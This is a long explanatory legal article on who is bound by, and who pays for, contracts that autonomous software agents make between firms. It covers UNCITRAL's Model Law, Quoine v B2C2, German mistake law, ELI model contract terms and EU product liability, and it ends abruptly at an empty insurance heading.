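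Article 7 only links a system's output to a person instead of to the system itself. It does not decide who pays for a loss or deal with forged messages. If an intruder sends B an order in cell 1's name, B has to prove who sent it under other rules, such as those in UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce. A surprising result does not by itself prevent attribution, though the surprised party may have other remedies.

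### When the agent runs on somebody else's platform

Older UNCITRAL texts assumed that the parties, or somebody acting for them, programmed or operated the system. A small manufacturer is more likely to rent an agent from a platform and can barely adjust the software. If the platform's rules attribute each order to the customer whose account it came from, and both A and C have accepted those rules, article 7(1) makes A the buyer. Without such a rule, attribution depends on the five factors, which can point to different firms. The table applies the factors to two invented arrangements for repairing cell 1.

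| Factor | A rents an agent from the platform | The platform keeps cell 1 running for a monthly fee |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | A connects the agent to cell 1 and switches it on | The platform installs and runs the agent |
| Control | A sets the spending limit and the cost of downtime | The platform sets the limit and the list of repair firms |
| Benefit | A gets the repair, and the platform a small fee per order | A gets a working cell, and the platform keeps what it saves on repairs |
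| Purpose of the contract | To repair A's machine at A's expense | To fulfil the platform's own duty to A |
| Established practice | C sends its invoices to A | C sends its invoices to the platform |

If A rents the agent, A is clearly the user. If the platform charges a monthly fee, the platform is probably the user, even though the broken machine belongs to A. Many real arrangements would fall between the two. For example, A might set the spending limit while the platform picks the repair firms and takes a commission from them. UNCITRAL does not rank the factors, so a repair firm that wants to know who will pay should insist on an express rule.

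Even a clear answer under article 7(2) may not identify the buyer. UNCITRAL leaves the law of agency unchanged and notes that the user may well be acting for someone else. If the platform books C in A's name and with A's authority, the booking is the platform's action, but the contract can still bind A. The Model Law also does not stop A from suing the platform if a badly designed agent caused the problem.

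### The Convention and the American statutes

The Model Law builds on the UN Electronic Communications Convention of 2005. Article 12 of the convention protects contracts that a person concludes with an automated message system, or that two such systems conclude with each other, even if no person reviewed the individual steps. The convention has no article on attribution. Kern finds it unclear whether the drafters meant to include autonomous systems, which they regarded as possible "at least in theory". The wording seems broad enough to include them, since it covers any program that initiates actions or responds to messages without human review each time.

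A treaty binds only the states that join it, and Kern counts 20 ratifications. UNCITRAL (2026) lists neither Germany nor the United States as a party in its overview of 1 September.

In the United States, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, adopted by nearly every state, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped form it, provided that their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". In these statutes, an "electronic agent" is a program, not a representative in the legal sense.

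The American statutes and article 5 of the Model Law reach much the same result on validity but differ on attribution. E-SIGN makes attribution a condition without explaining when it is met, while article 7(2) at least gives a test. American courts therefore have to fall back on general law. One possibility is ratification, in which a firm becomes bound by approving an act afterwards. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* introduces a discussion in which Bridget McCormack, head of the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman consider how ratification could bind companies to contracts that their AI agents negotiate. If A's technician read the log the next morning, let C's robot in and had the invoice paid, A would find it hard to deny the contract.

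### Few enactments and many borders

No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. The General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024, but UNCITRAL's September 2026 overview covers only model laws from 1985 to 2022. A state may have adopted some of the provisions without reporting it. Slow uptake would not be unusual. The Model Law's predecessor, the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, has reached 86 countries in almost three decades, by Kern's count.

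The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade may help. CILJ, a law journal, lists automated contracting among the subjects the law covers, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the law aims to make UNCITRAL's newer model laws easier for member states to adopt. But like those laws, it is only a template.

National laws differ on whether a machine can place a binding order. Kern describes a purchaser whose AI system orders parts from a seller abroad. The purchaser's law accepts the order, but the seller's law does not accept binding declarations from an autonomous system. In Kern's view, the seller can always invoke its own law to show that it never agreed to a contract.

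The European Union's rule is narrower. EU courts use the Rome I Regulation to find the law governing a contract, and under it, the law that would govern the contract if it were valid also determines whether the contract exists. If A and C have not chosen a law, this is normally the law of the country where C, the service provider, is based. A party may invoke the law of its own country to show that it did not consent, but only if the circumstances make it unreasonable to judge its conduct by the governing law.

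Suppose A is in Germany, and C is in a country whose courts recognise an acceptance only if a person approved it. If the parties chose no law, C's law governs and there is no contract, so A would have no contractual claim if the robot never arrived. If the parties validly chose German law, there probably is a contract unless C shows that it is unreasonable to hold C to German law, which would be difficult for a firm that advertises automatic booking in an international directory. Courts outside the EU apply their own rules and might decide differently.

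Sales of goods may also face a writing requirement. The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods usually requires no particular form, but states may insist on writing where a party has its place of business there. Kern names Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Chile, Argentina and Viet Nam, and concludes that an AI system cannot make a binding declaration in such sales. If Kern is right, the main obstacle is the electronic form, and e-mails between two purchasing managers might fail in the same way. Article 5 of the Model Law would not help, because it removes only the objection that no human took part. This would matter to A if supplier B were in Chile, but it would not affect the booking with C, which is mainly for a service.

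Firms can reduce the uncertainty by having people agree on the governing law and on attribution before their machines start dealing with each other. UNCITRAL suggests that parties may use its Model Law as guidance for such agreements. For firms that have never met, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) announces an open standard that lets agents find and verify the terms, governing law and dispute procedure attached to a transaction. The association sells dispute resolution and has an interest in the standard's success. The standard cannot remove the basic difficulty on its own, because if only machines have accepted the clause on governing law, a court must first decide whether a machine's acceptance counts.

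### Requests inside one firm

None of this applies when cell 1 asks cell 2 to take over the remaining pump housings. A program's declaration counts only if it belongs to a natural or legal person, and here both the request and the acceptance belong to A, which cannot make a contract with itself. It makes no difference that the two programs exchanged the same kinds of messages as they would with an outside firm, or that they used the word "contract". The Model Law does not apply either, since it covers only the use of systems to form or perform contracts.

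If cell 2 then ruins 40 housings, cell 1 has no warranty claim and there is nobody to sue for a refund. Any price that cell 2 quoted was only an input to the scheduling program. A can take the matter up with the software supplier, but under their purchase contract, not under the agreement between the cells. A is still responsible to its customer for delivering the housings on the promised date.

Inside the firm, accountability depends on how A has organised its work. One person chose the rule cell 1 uses to pick a partner, another may have set the cost of an idle hour, and a third was on shift when the housings went to cell 2. A can require each of them to explain their part, and it can change the rule the same afternoon without asking another company. But it has to decide in advance who will answer for which settings, or the log may contain the whole exchange without anyone being responsible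 for reading it.

Whether a request can form a contract depends on which legal persons the machines act for, not on where the machines are. If A transfers cell 2 to a subsidiary, the same request can become an offer from one company to another. The same can happen if a machine builder installs cell 2 in A's hall, operates it with its own staff and charges A for each housing. A change in the company's structure or a new service agreement can therefore turn an internal scheduling message into a contract, and the engineers who maintain the agents may learn of the change late.

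## What happens when a machine agrees to something its owner did not expect?

Suppose cell 1's agent also manages the spare spindles for all of factory A's cells. It buys them from supplier B at 6,000 euros each under the framework contract, ordering enough for six months minus those in stock. One spindle normally fails each month and two are in stock, so the agent orders four. In March, contaminated coolant ruins seven spindles. The agent has learned to give the latest month the most weight, so it now predicts seven failures every month. It subtracts the two in stock from 42 and orders 40, and B's sales agent accepts within a second. A's technicians have already replaced the coolant. At the usual rate of one failure a month, the 42 spindles would last three and a half years. The bill is 240,000 euros instead of 24,000.

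The order is easy to attribute to A, since A deployed the agent and wanted the spindles for its own machines. It is harder to determine whether A can withdraw from the order.

### Four routes to the same order

An order for 40 spindles could also reach B for quite different reasons:

- A programmer copied the ordering routine from one for screws, which come in boxes of ten. The agent correctly works out that A needs four spindles, and the routine multiplies the number by ten.
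- The agent sends "4.0", and the program at A that converts outgoing messages treats the point as a thousands separator, as German software often does. B receives an order for 40.
- An intruder changes the failure records, and the agent calculates correctly from false figures.
- Nothing malfunctions. The coolant ruins seven spindles, and the agent adapts to the new data as its designers intended.

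Under the reasoning of the German flight-booking judgment, A would owe nothing extra if B's own software misread a correct "4.0". The coolant case is harder because A cannot point to a software fault, a damaged message or an intruder.

### The Model Law on unexpected actions

Under Article 7(3) of the Model Law, attribution "shall not be denied on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected", so A cannot disown the order just because its managers did not expect it. In its draft guide of September 2024, UNCITRAL refers surprised parties to other rules, such as those on mistake or excused non-performance. The drafters also considered a rule on how to establish what a party intends or knows when a program acts for it. One suggestion was to look at the program's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. They dropped the rule and left the matter to judges because national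 requirements vary so much.

Article 8 offers a way out in narrow circumstances. It starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in business bears the risk of its output. The other party loses the right to rely on an action only if two conditions are met:

1. The party to which the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or ought to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

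The first condition depends on what A's managers could reasonably have expected when the agent placed the order, not on what they actually expected. A court would consider the type of transaction and the parties' earlier dealings. A would point out that it had never ordered more than six spindles at a time. B would reply that a firm whose agent reacts to the previous month's failures should expect a large order after a month with many failures. The court may also consider information A had about how the agent works, though UNCITRAL accepts that A might not readily understand it.

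The second condition is harder to meet. Nobody at B read the order, so B did not actually know anything. A reasonable person who had seen A's order history would probably have wondered about an order for ten times the usual number, but A might have been equipping a second hall. A's case would be much stronger if its buyer had told B in February that two of the cells were about to close.

If A meets both conditions, B cannot claim that there is a contract for 40 spindles. The article can also remove a single unexpected term, but removing the quantity would leave little to enforce. A would probably have to place a new order for four spindles.

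UNCITRAL wrote article 8 mainly with learning systems in mind, but the article also covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties. It does not cover a buyer at A who types 40 instead of 4, because the UN Electronic Communications Convention has a separate rule for people's input errors.

States may leave article 8 out. Many delegates thought existing law could deal with unexpected actions and feared that a special rule would interfere with national concepts of contract law and with trade usages. Article 8 also departs from UNCITRAL's usual aim of applying the same substantive law whatever the medium, because A would have a defence against a surprising order placed by its agent but not against one placed by a purchasing clerk. Other delegates thought some countries would find the article a useful supplement. If a state adopts it, the parties can agree otherwise,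 and ordinary rules on mistake apply alongside it. UNCITRAL did not settle who has to prove the two conditions.

### Quoine v B2C2

The leading judgment on a bargain that two programs made and people regretted is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. The trouble developed over six days in April 2017:

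1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program had been responsible for about 98% of the market-making trades, and it stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin.
2. The existing orders ran down. By 19 April, so few were left that Quoine's platform wrongly concluded that two customers, who had borrowed ether to trade with, no longer had enough collateral.
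3. The platform automatically bought ether for the two customers at the best price available, to repay their loans.
4. B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. For times when there were too few, its designer, Maxime Boonen, had entered a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The software now used it.

The two programs made 13 trades at 10 bitcoin per ether or a fraction less, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, among other things, that the contracts were invalid because the customers had bought by mistake.

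Four of the five judges rejected this. In their view, the customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would not fail, but had made no mistake about a term of the contracts, because both programs had worked as intended and had arrived at the price in the agreed way. The majority compared the customers to a buyer who relies on a third person's lie. A seller who knows nothing of the lie can still enforce the sale.

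The judges then considered what would follow if the mistake did count. Under Singapore law, it could undo the contract only if B2C2 knew of it, or had reason to know of it and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 was awake when the trades were made, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from the time of programming until the contract was formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he set out to exploit that.

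The trial judge had found that he did not. Boonen had reduced the fallback price twice, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in very unusual conditions. He thought trades at that price were unlikely. On the morning after the trades, he e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority gave the e-mail little weight because he wrote it after the contracts were made.

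Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, considered the same e-mail almost decisive. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he saw no reason to ignore the market conditions just because the parties had left their dealings to machines. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades were anything but the result of a fundamental error. B2C2 recognised the error at once, and nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or a third party. He would therefore have let the customers' side undo the trades.

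The majority's answer is more predictable, but it depends on both programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Boonen's intentions were therefore a reasonable guide to what his software would do. In the coolant case, the programmer gave A's agent a method of learning, and the figure of seven failures a month came from data that did not exist when the programmer finished. The trial judge had already expected the law to develop where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

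The problem is harder if B's agent also learns. It might find that accepting strange orders immediately is profitable because most customers pay rather than argue. If no programmer at B planned this, examining the programmers' state of mind would reveal nothing improper. However, the majority also counted what the person running a program learns before the contract is made. So if B's sales manager noticed the pattern in April and let the agent carry on, A could use this against B in a dispute over an order placed in May. The manager therefore has an awkward incentive not to look for such patterns.

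Mance's test starts from the result, so it works equally well for learning and fixed programs. A would still have trouble with it, because a price 250 times too high is almost certainly an error, while some customers do order 40 spindles at the normal price. Mance also relied on the trades being reversible without harm, which would be less true if B had started making the spindles.

### Avoiding the order under German law

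German law depends less on what the seller knew than on where the mistake occurred. Under section 119 of the German Civil Code, people may avoid a declaration if they did not intend its content, as with a slip of the pen. Section 120 extends this to declarations that are transmitted incorrectly. A mistake about the reasons for an order does not normally count, so a buyer who overestimates next year's demand still has to pay for the goods.

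In 2005, the Federal Court of Justice applied these rules to an online shop. An employee had entered a price of 2,650 euros for a laptop, but faulty software transferred it to the website as 245 euros. The court allowed the shop to avoid the sale, treating the software's error like a slip by the seller.

A could probably avoid the spindle order in two of the four versions. In one, A's conversion program turned "4.0" into 40. In the other, which closely resembles the laptop case, the agent correctly determined that A needed four spindles, but the copied routine multiplied the number by ten. In the versions with the falsified records and the contaminated coolant, the message contains the number the agent calculated, and the mistake lies in the reasons for that number. On the prevailing view that the agent is A's tool, A would probably have to pay for all 40. This seems harsh when an intruder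 caused the mistake, but B had no part in the intrusion either.

Miscalculations are an exception. In 1998, the Federal Court of Justice held that a party can abuse its rights by insisting on a contract if it knew of the other side's miscalculation, or deliberately avoided finding out, and performance would be plainly unreasonable for the mistaken party. This is narrower than article 8 of the Model Law, under which it can be enough that B should have noticed.

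A party that wants to avoid a declaration must do so without undue delay after discovering the mistake. The contract is then void from the start, but under section 122 A would have to compensate B for what B lost by relying on the order, up to what the contract would have been worth to B. If B had bought special steel, for instance, A would have to pay for the part that B could not use. B would get nothing if it knew or should have known of the mistake. Releasing A from the contract while compensating B was a compromise not available in the Singapore case.

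### Contract terms for surprises

Firms with a framework contract can settle all this before the first order. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer clauses for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. The clauses are meant to give firms the substance of the Model Law even in states that have not enacted it. The two are drafting them for the European Law Institute (ELI), which proposes improvements to European law, together with UNCITRAL. Version 7, dated 28 May 2026, is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies had not approved, so the wording may still change.

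The parties first decide which automated systems are "eligible". They can list them by name, set technical specifications or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. A list gives B the most certainty, but a learning agent may keep its name while its buying behaviour changes considerably. If A uses an ineligible agent, the parties can choose among three consequences in the draft: the contract does not cover the agent's actions, A is in breach of contract, or A bears the effects of those actions and compensates B for its losses. If they choose the third, they can add that A may not use an unexpected outcome as a defence.

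Each party must also set its system's parameters to match those in the contract, and warrants that it has done so. A separate definition of "unexpected outcome", which has three versions, covers surprises. Suppose the framework contract covers orders of replacement spindles up to 300,000 euros each, and A's managers have told the agent to keep a six-month supply but have not set a maximum number.

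| An outcome is unexpected if it | Result for the coolant order |
|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Not unexpected: these are replacement spindles, and 240,000 euros is below the ceiling |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the type of system and its purposes | Probably unexpected, although B can argue that learning agents are known to react to new data |
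| deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set | Not unexpected: the agent aimed for a six-month supply and merely overestimated it |

If the copied routine had multiplied the order by ten, the third definition would help A, because 40 spindles would be far more than the six-month supply the agent had calculated. That definition is therefore better at catching malfunctions than at catching surprising results of learning.

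The first definition can disadvantage B. Suppose the contract limits each order to ten spindles, but A forgets to enter this limit in its agent. The order for 40 is then outside the contract's parameters and counts as unexpected, so A may be released from it because of its own omission. B could still claim damages because A broke its promise to set the parameters correctly, but B would have to prove its loss instead of demanding the price.

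The user of an eligible system generally bears the legal effects of the system's actions, but the draft has four options for exceptions. In the following table, the parties have chosen the definition based on reasonable expectations, and a court agrees that the order was unexpected. The agent placed the order on Friday evening, B began cutting steel on Saturday, and A's technician found the order on Monday.

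| Option | What A has to do | Result for the 40 spindles |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | Nothing | A does not have to take them, even if B first hears of the problem when A refuses the delivery |
| Objection and joint review | Notify B promptly | A must take them unless B agrees otherwise, so the two will probably negotiate |
| Release or acceptance | Notify B promptly of its choice | A can refuse them, or keep all 40 if it decides that it can use them |
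| Release that can lapse | Notify B promptly | A can refuse them on Monday, but has to take them if it waits until the delivery three weeks later |

Objection and joint review does not need a separate definition, because it already includes a test of what A could reasonably expect. It also gives A the least protection, because B can refuse. Release or acceptance could favour A too much. If the price of spindles rose over the weekend, A could hold B to an order that A was free to reject. The draft does not define "prompt", and it makes a big difference whether the period starts when the agent places the order or when somebody discovers it.

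Unlike article 8, none of these options makes A's release depend on whether B should have noticed the problem. They also don't require A to pay for the steel that B cut on Saturday. The parties can add a clause that does, and a supplier that makes goods to order would be wise to insist on one.

The contract terms firms choose may matter beyond those firms. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that the European Commission was considering whether to integrate the UN Model Law into EU law or rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms. An external study due in 2026 was to guide the decision.

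### Who should bear the surprise?

There is a good case for leaving the risk with the owner. A chose the agent, decided how much freedom to give it and could have set a maximum quantity in a few minutes. B sees only an order and needs to know whether to start production. If any surprise were an excuse, A could also get out of an order whenever spindle prices fell by claiming it was unexpected. The majority in Singapore also reasoned that the traders had chosen a method that left no room for review and had not bargained for any.

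But a strict rule rewards sellers for not asking questions. One message to A's buyer would have cleared up the order for 40 spindles, and B could have known to ask because it had two years of earlier orders for comparison. Small firms that rent an agent may have little idea of how it learns, so they cannot easily guard against every result. Sharing the risk makes most sense where the seller could easily have spotted the problem and has not yet spent much on the order. If the spindles are a standard model, B can put them back on the shelf and loses little. If B makes them specially for A's machines, it could lose most of the price when A cancels late.

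By default, the owner should probably bear the consequences of an unexpected agreement, unless the other side should have noticed that something was wrong. German law adds the useful idea that a party who escapes a contract should pay for the other's wasted expenses. A and B could write both rules into their framework contract. For example, an order for more than 12 spindles could become final only after one working day. After that, A could still cancel because the outcome was unexpected, but would have to pay B's proven costs. The waiting period would help only if someone at A read the orders in time, and B would have to accept a day's delay on genuine large orders.

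Quoine's experience shows why such clauses need to be part of the contract. In a risk statement on its website, Quoine warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the Singapore Court of Appeal held that this statement was not part of its contract with B2C2, whose terms made completed orders irreversible.

A and repair firm C have no framework contract that could contain such a clause. The online directory where A's agent found C could include one in its terms, since the ELI draft also covers terms that a platform sets for dealings between its users. If the directory has no such terms, whether A can cancel a surprising booking depends on which country's law governs the contract, and A may not find out until after the robot has arrived.

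## Who pays when a service arranged by machines injures someone or causes a loss?

An order can bind A and C and still leave open who pays if the work goes wrong. Suppose three things happen after cell 1 has arranged its own repair:

- Firm C's robot takes a shortcut across a walkway in factory A's hall and breaks a technician's leg.
- The new spindle seizes at 18,000 revolutions per minute and wrecks the cell.
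- Cell 2 turns out to be unsuitable for the pump housings, and the line stands still for a day.

The technician has by far the best protection. A depends almost entirely on its contracts and its own insurance to cover the wrecked cell and the lost day.

### The injured technician

In Germany, the technician turns first to the statutory accident insurance, which employers finance. It pays for treatment, replaces part of the lost wages and, after a serious injury, provides a pension, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. In return, the technician generally cannot sue A or a colleague unless they caused the accident intentionally. Most American states have a similar system, called workers' compensation. In England, by contrast, an injured worker can sue a negligent employer, who must carry insurance for such claims.

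The employer's protection does not extend to outsiders such as C or the maker of C's robot. The German accident insurer takes over the technician's claims against them up to the amount it has paid. The technician can claim the rest, mainly compensation for pain and suffering, which the accident insurance does not cover. The insurer can also recover its costs from A if A was grossly negligent, for instance if a manager switched off the scanner that kept robots out of the walkway.

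A's protection can reduce what C pays. Suppose the technician's loss is 100,000 euros, and a court considers C 60% and A 40% to blame. Normally C would pay everything and then recover 40,000 euros from A, but A's protection prevents that recovery. German courts therefore usually hold an outsider like C liable only for its own share, here 60,000 euros.

C has to pay only if somebody at C was careless. German law has no general rule that makes the operator of a factory robot pay without fault, as it does for the keeper of a car. A careful operator chooses a suitable machine, maintains it, follows the manufacturer's instructions and reacts to warnings. If the robot had nearly hit someone twice that week and C kept using it, the technician has a good case. If C did everything one could expect and the robot still took the shortcut, C probably owes nothing.

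The way the machines made their agreement hardly affects the technician, who was not a party to it, but it could be evidence of carelessness. If the two agents agreed on the price and time but never exchanged a plan of the hall, a court might ask why people at A and C allowed the visit without one.

### Holbrook v. Prodomax

A death in Michigan led to one of the better-known lawsuits over an industrial robot. The case shows how claims spread across the firms behind an automated line, although it involved no machines negotiating with each other.

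In July 2015, Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at the car-parts maker Ventra Ionia, was working on a trailer-hitch assembly line when a robot entered her area and crushed her head. According to the trade publication Food Manufacturing, the American workplace safety agency OSHA found that the company had not been using lockout, which means cutting and locking off a machine's power before anyone works on it. OSHA fined the company $7,000 in January 2016.

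The husband of a Michigan worker killed by a robot sued five companies in March 2017. Nextgov's *A Rogue Robot is Blamed For Human Colleague's Gruesome Death* (2017) names them as Prodomax, Flex-N-Gate, FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric. Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* notes that her employer was not a party. This is probably because Michigan's workers' compensation law bars most suits against employers. The husband argued that the robot should never have been able to reach the place where she stood. Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* summarises his claim that the accident itself proved that the design was defective and the safety systems had failed.

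It took more than four years to remove two of the five defendants from the case. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* records that one robot maker left in August 2019, after the judge found that none of its machines were involved. In September 2021, a judge dismissed the claims against Flex-N-Gate because state law barred them.

In the 2021 decision, the Michigan court also treated software as a product. Product liability law often applies to a program only if it counts as one. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) reports that American courts had mostly declined to treat software this way and cautions that the ruling may be an outlier. Alexander (2021), who thinks the decision was the first of its kind, writes that nearly all programming reflects human judgment. That description fits a conventional assembly line, where somebody wrote the instructions, better than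 a robot that worked out its own route from data.

In a case like this, an agency can fine the employer for a missing precaution while the family seeks damages from the companies that built the equipment. More than one party is therefore responsible for the same accident, and the fine does not measure anyone's share of the blame.

### The EU's new product liability rules

If C was careful, the technician's best claim is against the manufacturer, which under European Union law is liable for injuries from defective products even if it was not careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (9 December before a correction in May 2026). A robot that C bought in 2025 normally stays under the old rules.

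The directive defines software as a product, settling a question that lawyers had disputed for decades. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a robot is still liable if the robot is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This definition limits the directive's relevance to software agents, because a purchasing agent that chooses an expensive or slow repair firm may work badly but is not unsafe.

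Suppose firm E made C's robot and firm F supplied the navigation software. C started using the robot in 2027. The robot learned from its trips that the walkway was usually empty at night, and it began to cut across. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. E therefore cannot defend the robot simply by showing that it stayed off walkways on the day of delivery.

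Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. E can still use this defence unless the defect is due to software within its control. E has control if it can send the robot updates, even through another company. A manufacturer that learns of the shortcut and fails to send a necessary safety update also loses the defence.

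E may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the robot was under E's control. Member states can remove this defence for certain products. The defence will probably be hard to use if the defect is a shortcut that E could have found by testing.

The technician can also sue F if F's component made the robot defective. E and F are then jointly and severally liable, so the technician can demand the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. If F was a small company when it sold its software, E may have agreed in advance not to claim the money back from F. C is not liable alongside them merely because it runs the robot, but it would be if it had built the robot for its own use, or had substantially modified it and then put it back into service.

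None of these firms can limit by contract what they owe the technician. National law cannot cap it either, whereas the German act of 1989 limited a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from one product or defect to 85 million euros.

### What the technician has to prove

The technician must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways. The next section covers how an investigator would reconstruct the robot's decision.

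1. The technician presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A medical report and a colleague's account of the accident might be enough.
2. The court then orders E to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as the robot's software versions and test results, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
3. If E does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
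4. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that typically results from it.
5. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is so complex, the technician only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

E can rebut each presumption. In the fifth step, the technician still has to offer more than the robot's complexity, because the defect must be likely and not just possible.

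Every member state had to change its law by 9 December 2026. Germany published its new act on 27 October 2026. A directive does not by itself give an injured person a claim against a private company, so courts in a country that missed the deadline have to apply the old national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

The German act's evidence rules go further than the directive's. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that courts can also order disclosure from firms that are not being sued, including suppliers and software providers. The technician could therefore sue E and still ask for C's logs. However, outsiders may refuse to reveal their trade secrets. If they do not comply with an order, a court can impose penalties, but the presumption applies only to defendants, so the technician has a reason to sue F as well as E. An independent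 expert can first examine sensitive material such as source code or training data, and only the other side's lawyers see the result.

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) warned the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, that the rules on disclosure and proof went further than the directive required and would create disproportionate bureaucracy. The upper house, the Bundesrat, wanted an explicit rule to protect repair firms that leave a product's performance, purpose and risk unchanged. The Bundestag adopted neither this rule nor an explicit ban on speculative requests for evidence.

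An ordinary repair does not make C a manufacturer, but fitting a 12,000-rpm spindle to a cell that runs at 18,000 rpm goes beyond an ordinary repair. If the cell's manufacturer had not foreseen the change and it created a new danger, a court might treat it as a substantial modification. If the spindle then broke apart and injured someone, C could owe compensation as if it had made the cell.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

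The directive compensates only natural persons, so A, as a company, has no claim of its own under it. Even a self-employed machinist could not claim for damage to a machine used only for business.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Other possible sources of payment |
|---|---|---|
| The technician's injury and lost wages | Yes | Accident insurance; C if it was careless |
| The technician's own phone, used at work and at home | Yes | C if it was careless |
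| The wrecked cell | No, it is business property | Contracts with B and C; machinery insurance |
| The new spindle | No, it is the product itself | Contract with B |
| A's idle hours | No, they are A's own business loss | Contracts with B and C; business interruption insurance |
| A's production data | No, A uses them professionally | Contract; cyber insurance |

National law outside the directive can still help a business whose property a product has destroyed. In a 1968 case about a farmer whose chickens had died after a vaccination, Germany's Federal Court of Justice required the vaccine's manufacturer to prove that it had not been at fault. A could use the same rule if the spindle had a cracked bearing. But the spindle in the example is a sound 12,000-rpm spindle in the wrong machine, so its manufacturer has done nothing wrong.

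### The wrecked cell

A's claim is therefore mainly against B, whose sales agent confirmed that the spindle suited cell 1. Suppose the repair costs 80,000 euros, a suitable spindle costs 6,000, and the cell stands idle for 72 hours at 300 euros an hour. A's loss is 107,600 euros.

Under German law, B must supply a suitable spindle whether or not it was at fault, but it owes damages only if it was responsible for the breach. The law presumes that B was responsible unless B shows otherwise. B might argue that it had no reason to doubt the catalogue it bought from the data firm, or that a program cannot be careless. Lawyers disagree on whether a firm answers for its programs in the same way as for its employees. A and B can avoid this dispute by agreeing in their framework contract that each answers for whatever its agent confirms. If B were abroad and the UN sales convention applied, A would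 not need to show fault. B could then owe the losses it should have foreseen when the contract was made, unless an obstacle beyond its control had prevented it from performing.

The contract can also limit how much B pays. If its cap is 50,000 euros for each incident, A bears the other 57,600. The cap does not apply if B acted intentionally. If it is in B's standard terms, it probably also does not apply if B was grossly negligent, for instance if a manager knew the speed ratings were wrong and let the agent keep selling.

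A could easily lose its claim before the cap becomes relevant. German commercial law requires a business buyer to inspect goods promptly and report visible defects, or the goods count as accepted. The spindle's speed rating is on its label, but if C's robot unpacked and fitted the spindle at night, nobody at A read the label, and B will argue that someone should have. A framework contract for machine orders should therefore specify who inspects the goods, or allow enough time for a person to inspect them the next day.

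A may also have a claim against C, because C's robot marked the job as finished after only a short test at low speed. C's standard terms might limit its liability to the price of the repair, 4,800 euros. German courts rarely accept such a low limit when a firm has breached a central duty, and fitting and testing the spindle was the whole purpose of the contract. If another country's law governs the contract, the limit might be enforceable.

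If B and C are both liable for the damage, A can usually claim it from either of them, as far as their caps allow. B and C must then settle their shares of the loss between themselves, although they have no contract with each other and may never have heard of each other. Both could object that cell 1's own controller ran the new spindle at 18,000 without checking its limit. If the court agrees that A was a quarter to blame, A's claim falls by 26,900 euros, to 80,700.

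### The lost day

The unsuitable machine cost A 7,200 euros, for 24 hours at 300 euros an hour. Since cell 2 belongs to A, A bears this loss itself unless the scheduling software was faulty.

The result changes if cell 1's agent sends the housings to G, an outside machining shop. G promised a tolerance in its capability description that its machine cannot hold, so it has broken its contract and normally owes damages. Without a framework contract, those damages may have no cap. G could face a claim for 7,200 euros on a 900-euro job, plus a 30,000-euro penalty that A owes its own customer for late delivery.

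German law gives G some protection, because a buyer who fails to warn the other side of the risk of an unusually high loss may have to bear part of it. A purchasing manager might mention the penalty on the phone, but a standard call for bids may have no field for it. Firms that let their agents deal with strangers could add one, along with a maximum liability that G's agent can use to calculate its price.

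Without a contract, A would have little chance of recovering the money, because German tort law protects people's health and property but generally does not cover purely financial loss. If the agent chose G because of a wrong record in the online directory, A can sue the directory's operator only under the terms A accepted when it joined. A's customer can claim compensation for the delay from A, but normally not from G.

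### Insurance

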